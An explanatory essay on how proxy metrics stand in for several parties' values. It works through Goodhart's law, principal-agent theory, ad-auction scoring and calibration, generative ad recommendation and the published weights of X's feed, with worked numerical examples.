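# Proxy objectives in delegated decisions: how several values become one metric, and what is lost

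## Handing a choice to a learning system: objectives, proxies and whose interests count

In online advertising, software decides which ad to show each time a person opens a web page or app, and no employee looks at the decision. The software contains a learning system, a program whose behaviour comes partly from recorded examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Before a company can hand the choice to this system, it must define a good result as a number. The people affected by the choice want several things from it, few of which are numbers to begin with.

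One such choice is which ad to show a woman who opens a news site on her phone. Three ads compete for the one free space: running shoes, a slimming pill and a warehouse job. Each advertiser wants to spend less on gaining a customer or applicant than that person is worth to it, and prefers people who would not have come without the ad. The platform, the company that runs the software and sells the space, wants revenue today but also wants readers and advertisers to come back. The woman wants to read the news and, if she has to see an ad, would like an honest one that she will not regret following. The choice also affects people who never see the ad, perhaps including someone who would have applied for the warehouse job if they had known about it.

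An objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to maximize or minimize. The true value of an outcome is how good it is by everything the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone measures it. In this example, that would include the sale, the platform's income, the woman's evening and the missed job. A proxy is a measurable quantity, such as the number of clicks, that stands in for the true value. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone or something else makes a choice.

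A proxy can be further from its goal than it appears. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount a medical case in which researchers looked for the entries in a patient's record that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none made sense as a cause. The records showed strokes only through billing codes for people who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received the diagnosis, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Similarly, a click shows only that somebody tapped the screen, and it counts the same whether the tap was eager or mistaken.

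### Why training needs a number

In a standard definition that Thomas and Uminsky quote, a program learns if its performance at some task, according to a performance measure, improves with experience. Deep learning uses networks with very many adjustable settings. Training a network means finding settings that reduce a cost function, a formula that turns the system's errors on the training data into one figure. The computer calculates this figure, adjusts the settings slightly to lower it, and repeats.

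A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose the platform has shown the slimming-pill ad 1,000 times and recorded 50 clicks, and that a simple model predicts the same chance of a click for everybody. Let the error be the average squared gap between the prediction and what happened, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. A prediction of 0.10 gives an error of 0.0500. A prediction of 0.05 gives 0.0475, the lowest possible, so training leads the model to predict 0.05. Now suppose that 40 of the 50 people regretted the click. The calculation and its result stay the same, because anything the formula does not include has no direct influence on the system. Regret could affect the system indirectly if it made people click less next month, but the effect would come late and appear only as a fall in clicks.

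After predicting clicks, the platform still has to choose an ad. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of optimisation as a function that scores every possible action and a rule that picks the one with the highest score. Real ad systems also weigh each advertiser's bid, but if all three advertisers pay the same price per click, bids don't affect the choice and the platform picks the ad with the most expected clicks. The figures below are invented.

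| Per 1,000 showings | Clicks | Sales or applications | Clickers glad afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Slimming pill | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Warehouse job | 10 | 3 | 9 |

The system shows the ad for the pill. The pill's seller gets five sales and the platform gets paid for 50 clicks, so both have reason to be satisfied. Of the people who saw the ad, 40 in a thousand clicked and regretted it, compared with 4 in a thousand for the shoes. People who never saw an ad produced no record, so they do not appear in any column.

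### The principal-agent problem, and three ways to go wrong

Economists call difficulties of this kind principal-agent problems. A principal hands a decision to an agent, who then acts in a way the principal would not have chosen. For example, a manager may run a firm for his own comfort at the shareholders' expense. Much of the theory concerns what the principal cannot see. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists the main gaps in knowledge, and each has a counterpart between an advertiser and a platform.

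- Moral hazard, or hidden action: the principal cannot observe whether the agent is serving her. The shoe shop sees a bill for clicks, but not the better showings that the platform may have passed over.
- Adverse selection, or hidden information: the principal cannot fully judge the agent before she signs. The shop picks a platform without knowing how well its software predicts.
- Non-verifiability: both sides may be able to see what happened, and still be unable to prove it to a court or a regulator.

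In this economic setting, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for problems between a principal and an agent. In the idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes it worthwhile for the agent to serve her, even if their goals conflict. An agent with the same incentives as the principal can still act against her wishes if either of them lacks information the other has.

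A manager has ambitions of his own, but on LaCroix's account a learning system has only the objective that people programmed into it. A badly chosen objective is therefore enough to cause a failure, even when everyone acts in good faith. LaCroix sorts such failures, known in the field as misalignment, along three axes.

The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective represents the principal's goal. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to forecast where crime will occur. Arrests are a better record of police activity than of crime. Heavily policed districts therefore produce more arrests, the software sends more police there, and the new arrest data seems to confirm the forecast. For the shoe shop, the corresponding gap is between clicks and new customers.

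The information axis concerns what people can observe and check. Even if the objective were written perfectly, the shop might have no way to confirm that the platform had pursued it. The principals axis concerns whose goals the system serves. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, who create, deploy or profit from a system, from stakeholders, whom the system affects. Improving one axis can worsen another. For example, an objective that includes more people's interests is harder to write down correctly.

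LaCroix's cases come from policing and science, but the ad also illustrates the principals axis. The system would still choose the pill if its click predictor were more accurate, or if the platform disclosed all its workings to the pill's seller. It serves two principals well and fails the woman, which is why LaCroix treats alignment as relative to a principal and a matter of degree.

The woman is awkward to classify, though, because LaCroix counts end users and consumers among the shareholders, and she is both, yet she has no more say over the objective than a stranger. The person who missed the warehouse job is only a stakeholder. An economist might add that neither is a principal in the usual sense, since neither delegated anything, and might call their losses externalities, costs that a bargain imposes on outsiders. Those terms are fair, but using them doesn't add the losses to the objective.

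LaCroix also makes a stronger claim, that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle. He reasons that if we could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the goal, we could use that measure to design a better proxy. His claim seems too strong. Surveying 500 people about whether they regret a click is too slow and expensive to guide each choice of ad, but it can still show that clicks and regret are rising together.

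### Goodhart's law in two wordings

Goodhart's law, the idea that a proxy becomes less reliable when people use it for control, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate, or measure of the money supply, that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said of this pattern that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

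Goodhart meant his remark as an aside, not a theory. An encyclopedia entry in his voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He calls it a throwaway line again in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. Even so, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) repeat the wording unchanged in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*.

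The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 article on the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

Goodhart's and Strathern's claims differ. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, and pressure on one in the hope of moving the other. Strathern described a single measure and dropped his "tend to". Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the shorter version misses the point. On his reading, Goodhart's warning applies to proxies for the hidden internal state of a complex system, not to targets set on the thing itself. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains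 a good measure of what it is meant to control. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about, even when a related quantity is much easier to measure. The shoe shop can partly do this by counting sales instead of clicks, but there is no similarly easy way to count the woman's interest in the matter.

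Economists already knew that people who face a target change their behaviour to meet it. The reposted entry adds that the authorities who set the target also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. The same risk applies to anyone who grades their own work. Thomas and Uminsky cite English hospitals, which had targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in less than four hours, but in a survey, 69% of patients said they were.

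Goodhart's law, as commonly used today, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Later writers have split the law into four variants.

### Whether machine learning is Goodhart's law by construction

Thomas and Uminsky apply Goodhart's law to machine learning. They argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about. Because training a deep-learning model consists of improving a metric, the measure is by definition the target, so AI should heighten whatever risks come with making measures into targets. Hennessy and Goodhart likewise write that using machine learning to allocate resources, for example through credit scores, brings it directly into tension with Goodhart's law.

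The definitional step is sound but proves less than it may appear to. The click predictor in the toy case was meant to minimize prediction error, and reducing that error puts no pressure on clicks. Pressure in Goodhart's sense starts when the platform uses the predictions to decide what people see, and when advertisers rewrite their ads to attract more clicks.

Many proxies also work well enough. Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, together with qualitative accounts and the involvement of the people affected. LaCroix points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as a success that owes something to its narrow target and easily formalised objective. Mathematicians have begun to study when proxies work and when they fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes these three forms of the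 law. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe formal work that separates proxies whose optimisation serves the intended goal from those whose optimisation harms it.

Hennessy and Goodhart work out a case in which the damage is partly repairable. A statistician fits a scoring formula to honest records and publishes it, and the next group of people inflate their entries to raise their scores. If an entry has a weight of 0.5 in the formula, and inflating it costs a person half the square of the amount added, each person's best move is to add 0.5, which raises the score by 0.25 and costs 0.125. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract 0.25 from everybody's score and predict as well as before. People still waste effort on inflating their entries, because anyone who stopped would lose 0.25 of score to save 0.125 of cost. The repair also requires knowing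 what manipulation costs, and a platform may not know this about the sellers of slimming pills.

The argument from construction gives a reason to check each proxy, and the check may or may not find a problem. Ad selection looks like one of the harder cases because its proxy is easy to count, several principals with different interests depend on the result, and advertisers can respond to whatever the system rewards.

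The table of three ads shows one loss from counting clicks and a separate loss from maximising them. A count of clicks leaves out the regret and the missed job, however it is used afterwards. The second loss occurs only when a system searches for the ad with the most clicks. Clicks rank the shoes and the warehouse job in the same order as gladness does (20 against 10 for clicks, 16 against 9 for gladness), so an analyst who had seen only ads like these would have decent grounds for trusting clicks. The slimming pill breaks that pattern, and the search will pick it out.

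## How an online ad auction turns several interests into one score

In the three-ad example, every advertiser paid the same price per click, so the platform could rank the ads by expected clicks alone. Real advertisers offer different prices and want different results, such as website visits or purchases. Large platforms therefore run an auction each time an ad space becomes available, and the ad with the highest score wins. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calculates that score.

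### One impression, step by step

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. On Meta's apps it comes about as follows.

1. The advertiser chooses a business objective, such as more website visitors or more downloads of an app. It also supplies the ad and chooses an audience, by age and location, by interests, or from a list of people who have already visited its site.
2. When somebody scrolling through an app is about to reach a spot for an ad, the system gathers the ads whose chosen audience includes that person.
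3. For each of these ads, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the person is to take the action the advertiser wants. Meta calls this prediction the estimated action rate.
4. The system multiplies the estimated action rate by the bid, which is the amount the advertiser will pay for the action.
5. It takes into account a quality score, which other models produce.
6. The ad with the highest result, which Meta calls total value, appears on the screen.

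Step 4 gives an expected revenue. If an advertiser bids $2 for a click and the person has a 1% chance of clicking, the impression is worth 2 cents. The industry usually states this per thousand impressions and abbreviates it to eCPM, for effective cost per mille:

expected revenue score (eCPM) = bid × estimated action rate × 1,000

Here that comes to $20. The platform may receive less, because the winner of an auction often pays less than it bid.

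Meta describes the goal as the most total value "for both people and the advertisers". The bid represents the advertiser's interest. People's interests are represented by the estimated action rate, on the assumption that they act on ads they find useful, and by the quality score. An Instagram help page lists some of that score's inputs: whether people hide the ad, what feedback they give, and signs of low quality such as too much text in the image, sensational language or engagement bait (appeals for likes and comments). Instagram adds that the company may make adjustments that affect who wins and what they pay.

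### Google's version

Google ranks search ads by a score called Ad Rank. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Google calculates Ad Rank once to decide whether an ad may appear and again to decide where.

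Google's simplified example has seven advertisers with Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. If an ad needs at least 0 to appear anywhere and 40 to appear above the search results, two ads go to the top, two go lower down and three do not run. The minimum protects users in a way that a pure ranking doesn't, because a space can stay empty when every candidate is poor. The protection is partial because the bid is part of Ad Rank. An advertiser can raise its score by bidding more as well as by improving its ad, and Google recommends both.

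The two companies also measure quality differently. Google's measurements include the expected click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click), the ad's relevance and people's experience of the landing page. An ad that attracts many clicks can therefore gain in both predicted value and quality. Instagram lists hides and complaints among its measurements, and these can count against an ad even when many people click it. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's click-prediction model for search ads, notes that companies often treat clicks as the main signal of how useful ads are to users, a signal on which the slimming pill in the earlier example would do well.

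### The price of a quality penalty

Two invented ads show how much depends on the quality term. Ad A sells a dubious supplement and ad B a useful course.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Expected revenue score, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A (supplement) | $1.00 | 4% | $40 |
| Ad B (course) | $2.00 | 1.5% | $30 |

B's advertiser offers twice as much for a click, but A gets more than twice as many clicks, so A wins on expected revenue. If the platform deducts a dollar amount from A's score for poor quality, A still wins unless the deduction exceeds $10 per thousand impressions. The deduction is therefore a price that the platform puts on users' interests. If 30 of the 40 people who click on A regret it, a deduction of $8 takes off about 27 cents for each regretted click, and the platform would have to take off more than 33 cents to change which ad people see.

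A seller can also outbid the deduction. If the supplement company raises its bid to $1.25, A scores $50, and the platform must deduct more than $20 to keep it from winning. Multiplying by a quality factor instead has the same problem. A factor of 0.7 lowers A's score from $40 to $28, just below B's, but the higher bid raises it to $35.

In a second-price auction, a common design, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Under this rule, with no deduction, A needs a score of $30 to match B, so it pays 75 cents a click and the platform earns $30 per thousand impressions. With a deduction of $8, A has to reach $38 before the deduction, so it pays 95 cents a click and the platform earns $38. People see the same supplement ad, and the platform keeps the extra $8. With a deduction of $12, B wins, pays about $1.87 a click, and brings in $28. In this simple auction, the penalty raises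 the platform's income until it is large enough to protect people, at which point income falls below what it was with no penalty. Google tells advertisers that better ads often cost less per click, which fits the first part of this pattern because it implies that worse ads often cost more.

### How a model learns a click rate

The 4% in the table is a prediction. To produce such predictions, engineers train a model on a log of past impressions, each with the label 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. Anil and colleagues train Google's model with logistic loss, also called log-loss. For an impression with label y and predicted click probability p, it is

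loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any impression, because the other is multiplied by zero. A prediction of 4% costs 3.22 if the person clicks and 0.04 if she does not.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 impressions of ad A with 40 clicks, and a simple model has to give all of them the same p. The average log-loss is 0.176 for a prediction of 2%, 0.168 for 4% and 0.181 for 8%. The loss is lowest at the observed frequency, as the squared error was in the earlier example. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A prediction of 0.1% for somebody who then clicks gives a loss of 6.9, whereas a squared error cannot exceed 1.

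Google's model has billions of adjustable weights and trains on more than a hundred billion examples. It goes through the log once, in chronological order, because people's clicking habits change, and engineers score each prediction before the model trains on that example. Most impressions lead to no click, so engineers discard many of the unclicked ones to save computing time and count each remaining one more heavily. If they kept 40 of ad A's 960 unclicked impressions beside its 40 clicks, an uncorrected model would learn a click rate of 50%. Counting each remaining unclicked impression 24 times restores the actual rate of 4%.

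A person may leave an ad unclicked because she was not interested or because she never scrolled down to it. Anil and colleagues also remove some of the impressions that the user very probably did not see, judging by the ad's position on the page. A click can be just as ambiguous, but they describe no similar step for clicks that people made by mistake or later regretted.

### Why the predictions must have the right size

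To pick the ad people are most likely to click, a model only has to rank the ads correctly. When the platform multiplies the predicted click probabilities by advertisers' bids, the size of those probabilities matters too. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people click, so that about 4 in 100 people click when it predicts 4%.

In the auction between A and B, suppose the model doubles every prediction. A now scores $80 and B $60. The order is the same, but the gap has grown from $10 to $20, so a $12 quality deduction no longer keeps A, the supplement, from winning. The error has halved the weight of users' interests relative to revenue, although nobody changed the policy on quality. Inflated predictions also make it harder to tell when it is best to show no ad, which Anil and colleagues give as one reason for needing calibrated values.

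Click predictions must also be accurate for each ad, not just on average. Their example is a search for "yarn for sale", where one shop's ad has an estimated click rate of 15.3% and another's has 10.4%. If both ads had the same number of impressions and the model predicted 12.85% for each, it would predict the total number of clicks correctly. But with equal bids of $1 per click, the auction would treat the ads as tied, even though they are worth $153 and $104 per thousand impressions.

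Advertisers can lose money in the same way. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026) tests corrections to click predictions in a simulated second-price auction, where a bidder offers its predicted click probability times a fixed value per click.

If a click is worth $1 and the true chance of one is 2%, the impression is worth 2 cents. A bidder whose model predicts 3% will pay a market price of 2.5 cents and lose half a cent on average.

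Engineers usually correct such errors after training. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework*, a 2025 paper on streaming ads by researchers at Spotify, uses a method called temperature scaling. It converts the model's raw output z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where engineers choose T so that predictions match observed frequencies. For a raw output of −3, the probability is 4.7% if T is 1 and 7.6% if T is 1.2. The correction does not change the order of predictions for any one kind of action, but it can change who wins the auction once predictions are combined with bids.

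A correction made at the model's output may no longer hold by the time of the auction. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined a Microsoft Ads score for the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, checking it against relevance judgments rather than clicks. At the model's output, the average gap between the score and observed relevance was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in another. Just before the auction, after filters had removed some of the candidates, the gaps were 7.84 and 8.09 points.

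The model had not changed, but among ads with similar scores, the filters had kept a larger share of the irrelevant ads than of the relevant ones. For example, a score of 0.80 is accurate if 80 of the 100 ads with that score are relevant. If a filter passes 50 of those ads and only 36 of the 50 are relevant, their score is still 0.80, but the true share is 72%.

Somani and colleagues then corrected the scores just before the auction, in a 20-day randomised test on 5% of searches in the two regions. The platform showed fewer ads (coverage fell by 3.1% and 9.2%), mainly because irrelevant ones no longer passed the quality thresholds. The click-through rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and the rate at which people quickly went back from the advertiser's page, a rough sign of dissatisfaction, fell by 1.2% and 2.4%. Revenue did not change significantly. At least some of the poor ads on that platform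 had been shown because of a measurement error.

### From clicks to conversions, and automated bidding

A click is worth little to most advertisers unless it leads to a later action, such as a purchase or sign-up, which the industry calls a conversion. Meta's *Bidding overview* lists targets that an advertiser can choose, some closer to the sale than others, including impressions, link clicks, landing page views, conversions, and the value of what people buy. The choice determines who gets the ad. In Meta's example, an advertiser whose campaign objective is app installs can bid $10 for each install, or choose reach as the target and bid $10 for 1,000 daily unique views. Meta bills by the impression in both cases.

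Suppose one person has a 3% chance of clicking on the course ad and a 5% chance of buying after clicking. Another has a 1% chance of clicking and a 30% chance of buying after clicking. A system optimizing for clicks would rank the first person higher, but one optimizing for sales would rank the second higher, because their overall chance of buying is 0.30%, compared with 0.15% for the first.

With automated bidding, the advertiser in the same example names the amount it will pay for a result, say $10 a sale, and software calculates that an impression is worth 1.5 cents for the first person and 3 cents for the second. Meta calls the outcome an effective bid, which it calculates from the bid amount, the advertiser's bidding strategy and the probability of the result. According to an engineering post by Meta (2024), its Advantage+ tools also automate the choice of audience and the division of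 the budget, as well as adjustments to bids. The advertiser is then relying on the company that sells the space to decide how much to offer for it, which is a clear case of the hidden action that LaCroix describes.

Conversions are closer than clicks to what the advertiser wants, and paying for them can move some of the risk to the platform. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* explains that an advertiser who chooses to pay for conversions owes nothing for clicks that don't lead to one. Conversions are rarer than clicks, so the model has fewer positive examples to train on. Whether they bring profit depends on how many of the buyers would have come without the ad.

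Changing the target may make no difference to users. Suppose that 10% of the people who click on ad A buy the supplement and 20% of those who click on ad B buy the course, and that both advertisers bid $10 a sale. Ad A produces 4 sales per thousand impressions and ad B produces 3, so the scores are $40 and $30, as before. At the same bid, a sale of a useless product counts as much as a sale of a good one.

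A model can also predict revenue well when the estimates it combines are wrong. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) concerns an online marketplace that ranks sponsored listings partly by the probability of a sale times the price. For auction items, the probabilities were less accurate than for fixed-price items, and the current price was never above the final price, but predicted revenue still tracked actual revenue closely. The predictions are good enough for ranking by revenue, but reusing the probabilities for another purpose, such as estimating what buyers want, would carry over their errors.

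Platforms usually report improvements in the metrics they are trying to raise. Meta (2026) credits a new ranking model on Instagram with 3% more ad conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. In its 2024 post, the company reported a 22% increase in return on ad spend for advertisers who turned on certain targeting features, though these advertisers may differ from those who didn't. These figures don't measure whether people were glad they had followed the ads.

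### No term for who is reached

The system compares the available ads for each person separately, and no term in the score depends on who else has seen an ad. If an ad for a warehouse job has been shown almost entirely to one group of people, its score for the next member of that group does not fall as a result. Delivery can therefore be unequal even when the advertiser asked for a broad audience.

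Some rules apply before the auction. For example, Meta does not let advertisers of housing, jobs or credit choose their audience by age or gender. This widens the set of people who may see an ad, but the score still determines which of them see it.

### Systems that generate the recommendation directly

Some newer systems replace part of this process with generative recommendation. Each ad has a short code whose first symbols stand for a broad group of ads and whose later symbols narrow it down. A model produces the code one symbol at a time, as a language model produces a sentence, so it picks an ad without scoring every candidate. At each step it keeps only a limited number of promising partial codes, a procedure called beam search.

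Training on past behaviour makes such a model good at producing ads that people are likely to interact with, but these are often not the ads that bring in the most money. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It compares the ten ads with the highest eCPM for a request with the ten that the platform's model rated most likely. The average overlap was 2.1%, or about one shared ad in every five requests.

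Their system, GR4AD-X, uses eCPM at three points. During training, each partial code receives the average eCPM of the sampled ads that begin with it. During generation, the system chooses which partial codes to keep by combining their ranks by likelihood and by predicted value. It combines ranks instead of adding the scores because the scores are not calibrated on a common scale, the same difficulty that arises when a platform multiplies probabilities by money. Finally, it re-ranks the complete candidates using eCPM and predictions of how far people will go towards a conversion.

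These changes raised the overlap, measured before the final re-ranking, to 29.8%. In live tests, the complete system earned 3.07% more revenue than its predecessor, GR4AD. The three eCPM steps contributed 1.07 percentage points of that gain, and better codes and a larger model contributed the rest.

Tencent's system UniVA, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *UniVA*, tested on WeChat Channels, goes further in one respect: it writes commercial information into the code itself. The last symbol reflects the size of the bid, along with the advertiser's industry, goal and target return. When several eligible ads share a code, the one with the highest bid wins. At each step the system adds two numbers for every possible next symbol:

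combined score = likelihood score + α × predicted commercial return

Engineers set the weight α in advance. When α is zero, the predicted return does not directly affect the choice of symbol, although training has already rewarded the model for higher eCPM.

In an offline test, UniVA's top 100 ads included the one a person interacted with next 37.04% more often than the baseline's did. In a live test on 20% of traffic from 7 to 11 March 2026, UniVA raised gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, by 1.50%. Five days are enough to detect a change in sales, but not to find out whether people are satisfied with what they bought or start to ignore ads.

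Both teams call their work value alignment, by which they mean agreement with commercial value. In writing about AI more generally, the phrase usually means agreement between a system's behaviour and what people value, and LaCroix would ask which people. Here, users' interests are represented mainly by predictions of what they will click on or buy. With eCPM as the reward, a system better aligned with commercial value would choose the supplement over the course more reliably.

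### Whose interests enter the score

The table shows what Meta's three terms cover for each party. Google's Ad Rank is broadly similar but also has minimum thresholds.

| Party | What enters | Through which term | What does not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Getting the chosen action at an acceptable price | Bid and estimated action rate | Whether the customer would have come without the ad |
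| Platform | Expected income from this impression | Bid times estimated action rate | Later income, except where the quality score protects it |
| Person who sees the ad | Her likely response, and other people's complaints about the ad | Estimated action rate and quality score | Regret that leaves no record |
| Person who does not see the ad | Nothing | None | The job or course she never heard about |

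The third row depends heavily on timing. A woman who buys the supplement may need two months to conclude that it does nothing. By then the log contains her click and purchase, which have helped raise the estimated action rate for people like her. If she never hides or reports the ad, the quality score does not reflect her disappointment.

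## What a single score cannot represent

The ad score leaves out regret that comes two months after a purchase because nobody recorded it in time. Scores also lose values that people do record. This happens when someone writes the formula, before any system tries to raise the score. The formula can omit a value, trade it against the others at one fixed rate, or represent it in the wrong form, as when people care how a benefit is divided and the formula only adds it up.

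In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when proxies do harm, Neth sorts proxies in a similar way. Some depend on only a few of the features that matter. Others include every feature but combine them too simply, as when somebody cares about αx + βy, does not know the weights, and uses x + y instead. Still others use a different feature because it correlates with the right one, as clicks often do with gladness.

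### Leaving a value out

Leaving a value out of a formula still sets a rate of exchange, because it has the same effect as giving that value a weight of zero. A system that maximizes clicks and doesn't measure regret, for example, will trade any amount of regret for one more click.

Omitting a measure is different from omitting a value, and sometimes protects the value. When Twitter, now X, published the formula for its feed in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that the formula did not seem to use predictions of whether a person would pause over a post while scrolling. It described this as a good thing, because people also stare at trashy posts they would never share. The formula that X released in August 2026 does count time. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis whose writer used AI to go through the code, each predicted second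 on a post adds 0.004 to its score. At that rate, 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

### What the ratio between two weights asserts

X's feed ranks posts by a weighted sum, multiplying each of about 60 predictions by a fixed weight and adding the results. Most of the predictions are of how likely the viewer is to interact with the post. An ad auction is similar, except that the advertiser's bid replaces the weight. Other companies disclose less about their feeds. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the predictions behind each post's relevance score but gives no weights.

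*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August release, lists the main weights. The last column divides each weight by the weight of a like.

| Predicted action | Weight | In likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
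| Report the post | −234 | −468 |

A reply has ten times the weight of a like, so raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point improves the score as much as raising the chance of a like by ten points. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking post P and a 1% chance of replying to it. P scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Post Q, with a 6% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Q appears higher because its 2-point lead in replies adds more to the score than its 14-point deficit in likes subtracts.

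A single fixed weight counts every reply the same, whoever the viewer is and even if the reply is angry. In August 2026, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported on a study of 715 American users of X. The feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the users' stated values. Ziv Epstein, a co-author, pointed to the heavy weight on replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor, but said X had since reduced the problem by giving it a "15x boost" for friends' posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the released code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large rather than fifteen.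 X now uses two fixed weights instead of one. This may help if friends quarrel less than strangers, but an angry reply to a friend's original post now counts for more than before.

The rates also change. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Sol Messing read the first 2023 figures as making a reply worth 27 retweets. Twitter then replaced the file, and the new weights, listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, made a reply worth 13.5 retweets. In the 2026 release, a reply is worth 5. Replies are very unlikely to have lost four-fifths of their value to readers in that time. The company changed its policy or its models, and treating the ratio as a considered judgment about the worth of conversation reads too much into it.

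A larger misreading followed the August release, when people divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have much effect. If the chance of a like is 10% and the chance of a report is 1 in 10,000, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023.

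The note is right about how the formula works, but the rate of 468 likes to one report remains. If the predictions are calibrated, 100,000 viewers like that one will produce about 10,000 likes and 10 reports. The likes add 5,000 to the total score, or 0.5 each, and the reports subtract 2,340, or 234 each. One expected report therefore offsets 468 expected likes in the ranking, although no single angry reader can cancel likes that a post already has. Perhaps 468 is a reasonable rate, since a report can mean that something is badly wrong. But engineers who chose the number so that a rare event would affect the score also decided how many likes a report should offset, whether or not they meant to.

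### Choosing the weights

At most companies, employees choose these weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) try to find a more rigorous way to choose them. Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom offers the better item, meaning the one the user would value more on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item, takes a weighted sum of the predictions, and shows the item with the higher score first. The user does well if the better item comes first.

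Two properties of a behaviour determine its best weight for the user. Value-faithfulness is how much more often the user does it with the better item than with the worse one. A like usually has more of it than a click, because people click on plenty of things they turn out not to want. The other property is the variance of the prediction, which tends to be high when there are few past examples to learn from. When the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weight is proportional to

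value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and likes have 0.3 and 0.06. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives 10 for clicks and 5 for likes, so clicks should get twice the weight of likes, even though their value-faithfulness is only a third as high. In the model, these weights put the better item first about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for weights based on value-faithfulness alone.

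A low weight can therefore mean that the model predicts a behaviour badly, not that the designers care little about it. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring the designers' values from X's list.

Producers respond to the weights in a score, for example by writing clickbait titles. In the model, this does not change which weights are best for users, because both producers put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out. Producers are better off when the weight falls on behaviours that are hard to manipulate, since they waste less effort keeping up with each other. The efforts cancel out because the model assumes that manipulation is equally easy for both producers. If one could produce clickbait more easily than its rival, it could gain a lasting advantage, and the best weights for users might change too.

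Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data covering about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later tied the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The researchers estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. The estimated weights produced more user value than either Facebook's weights or weights that ignored variance. The top links also included less misinformation and came from better sources.

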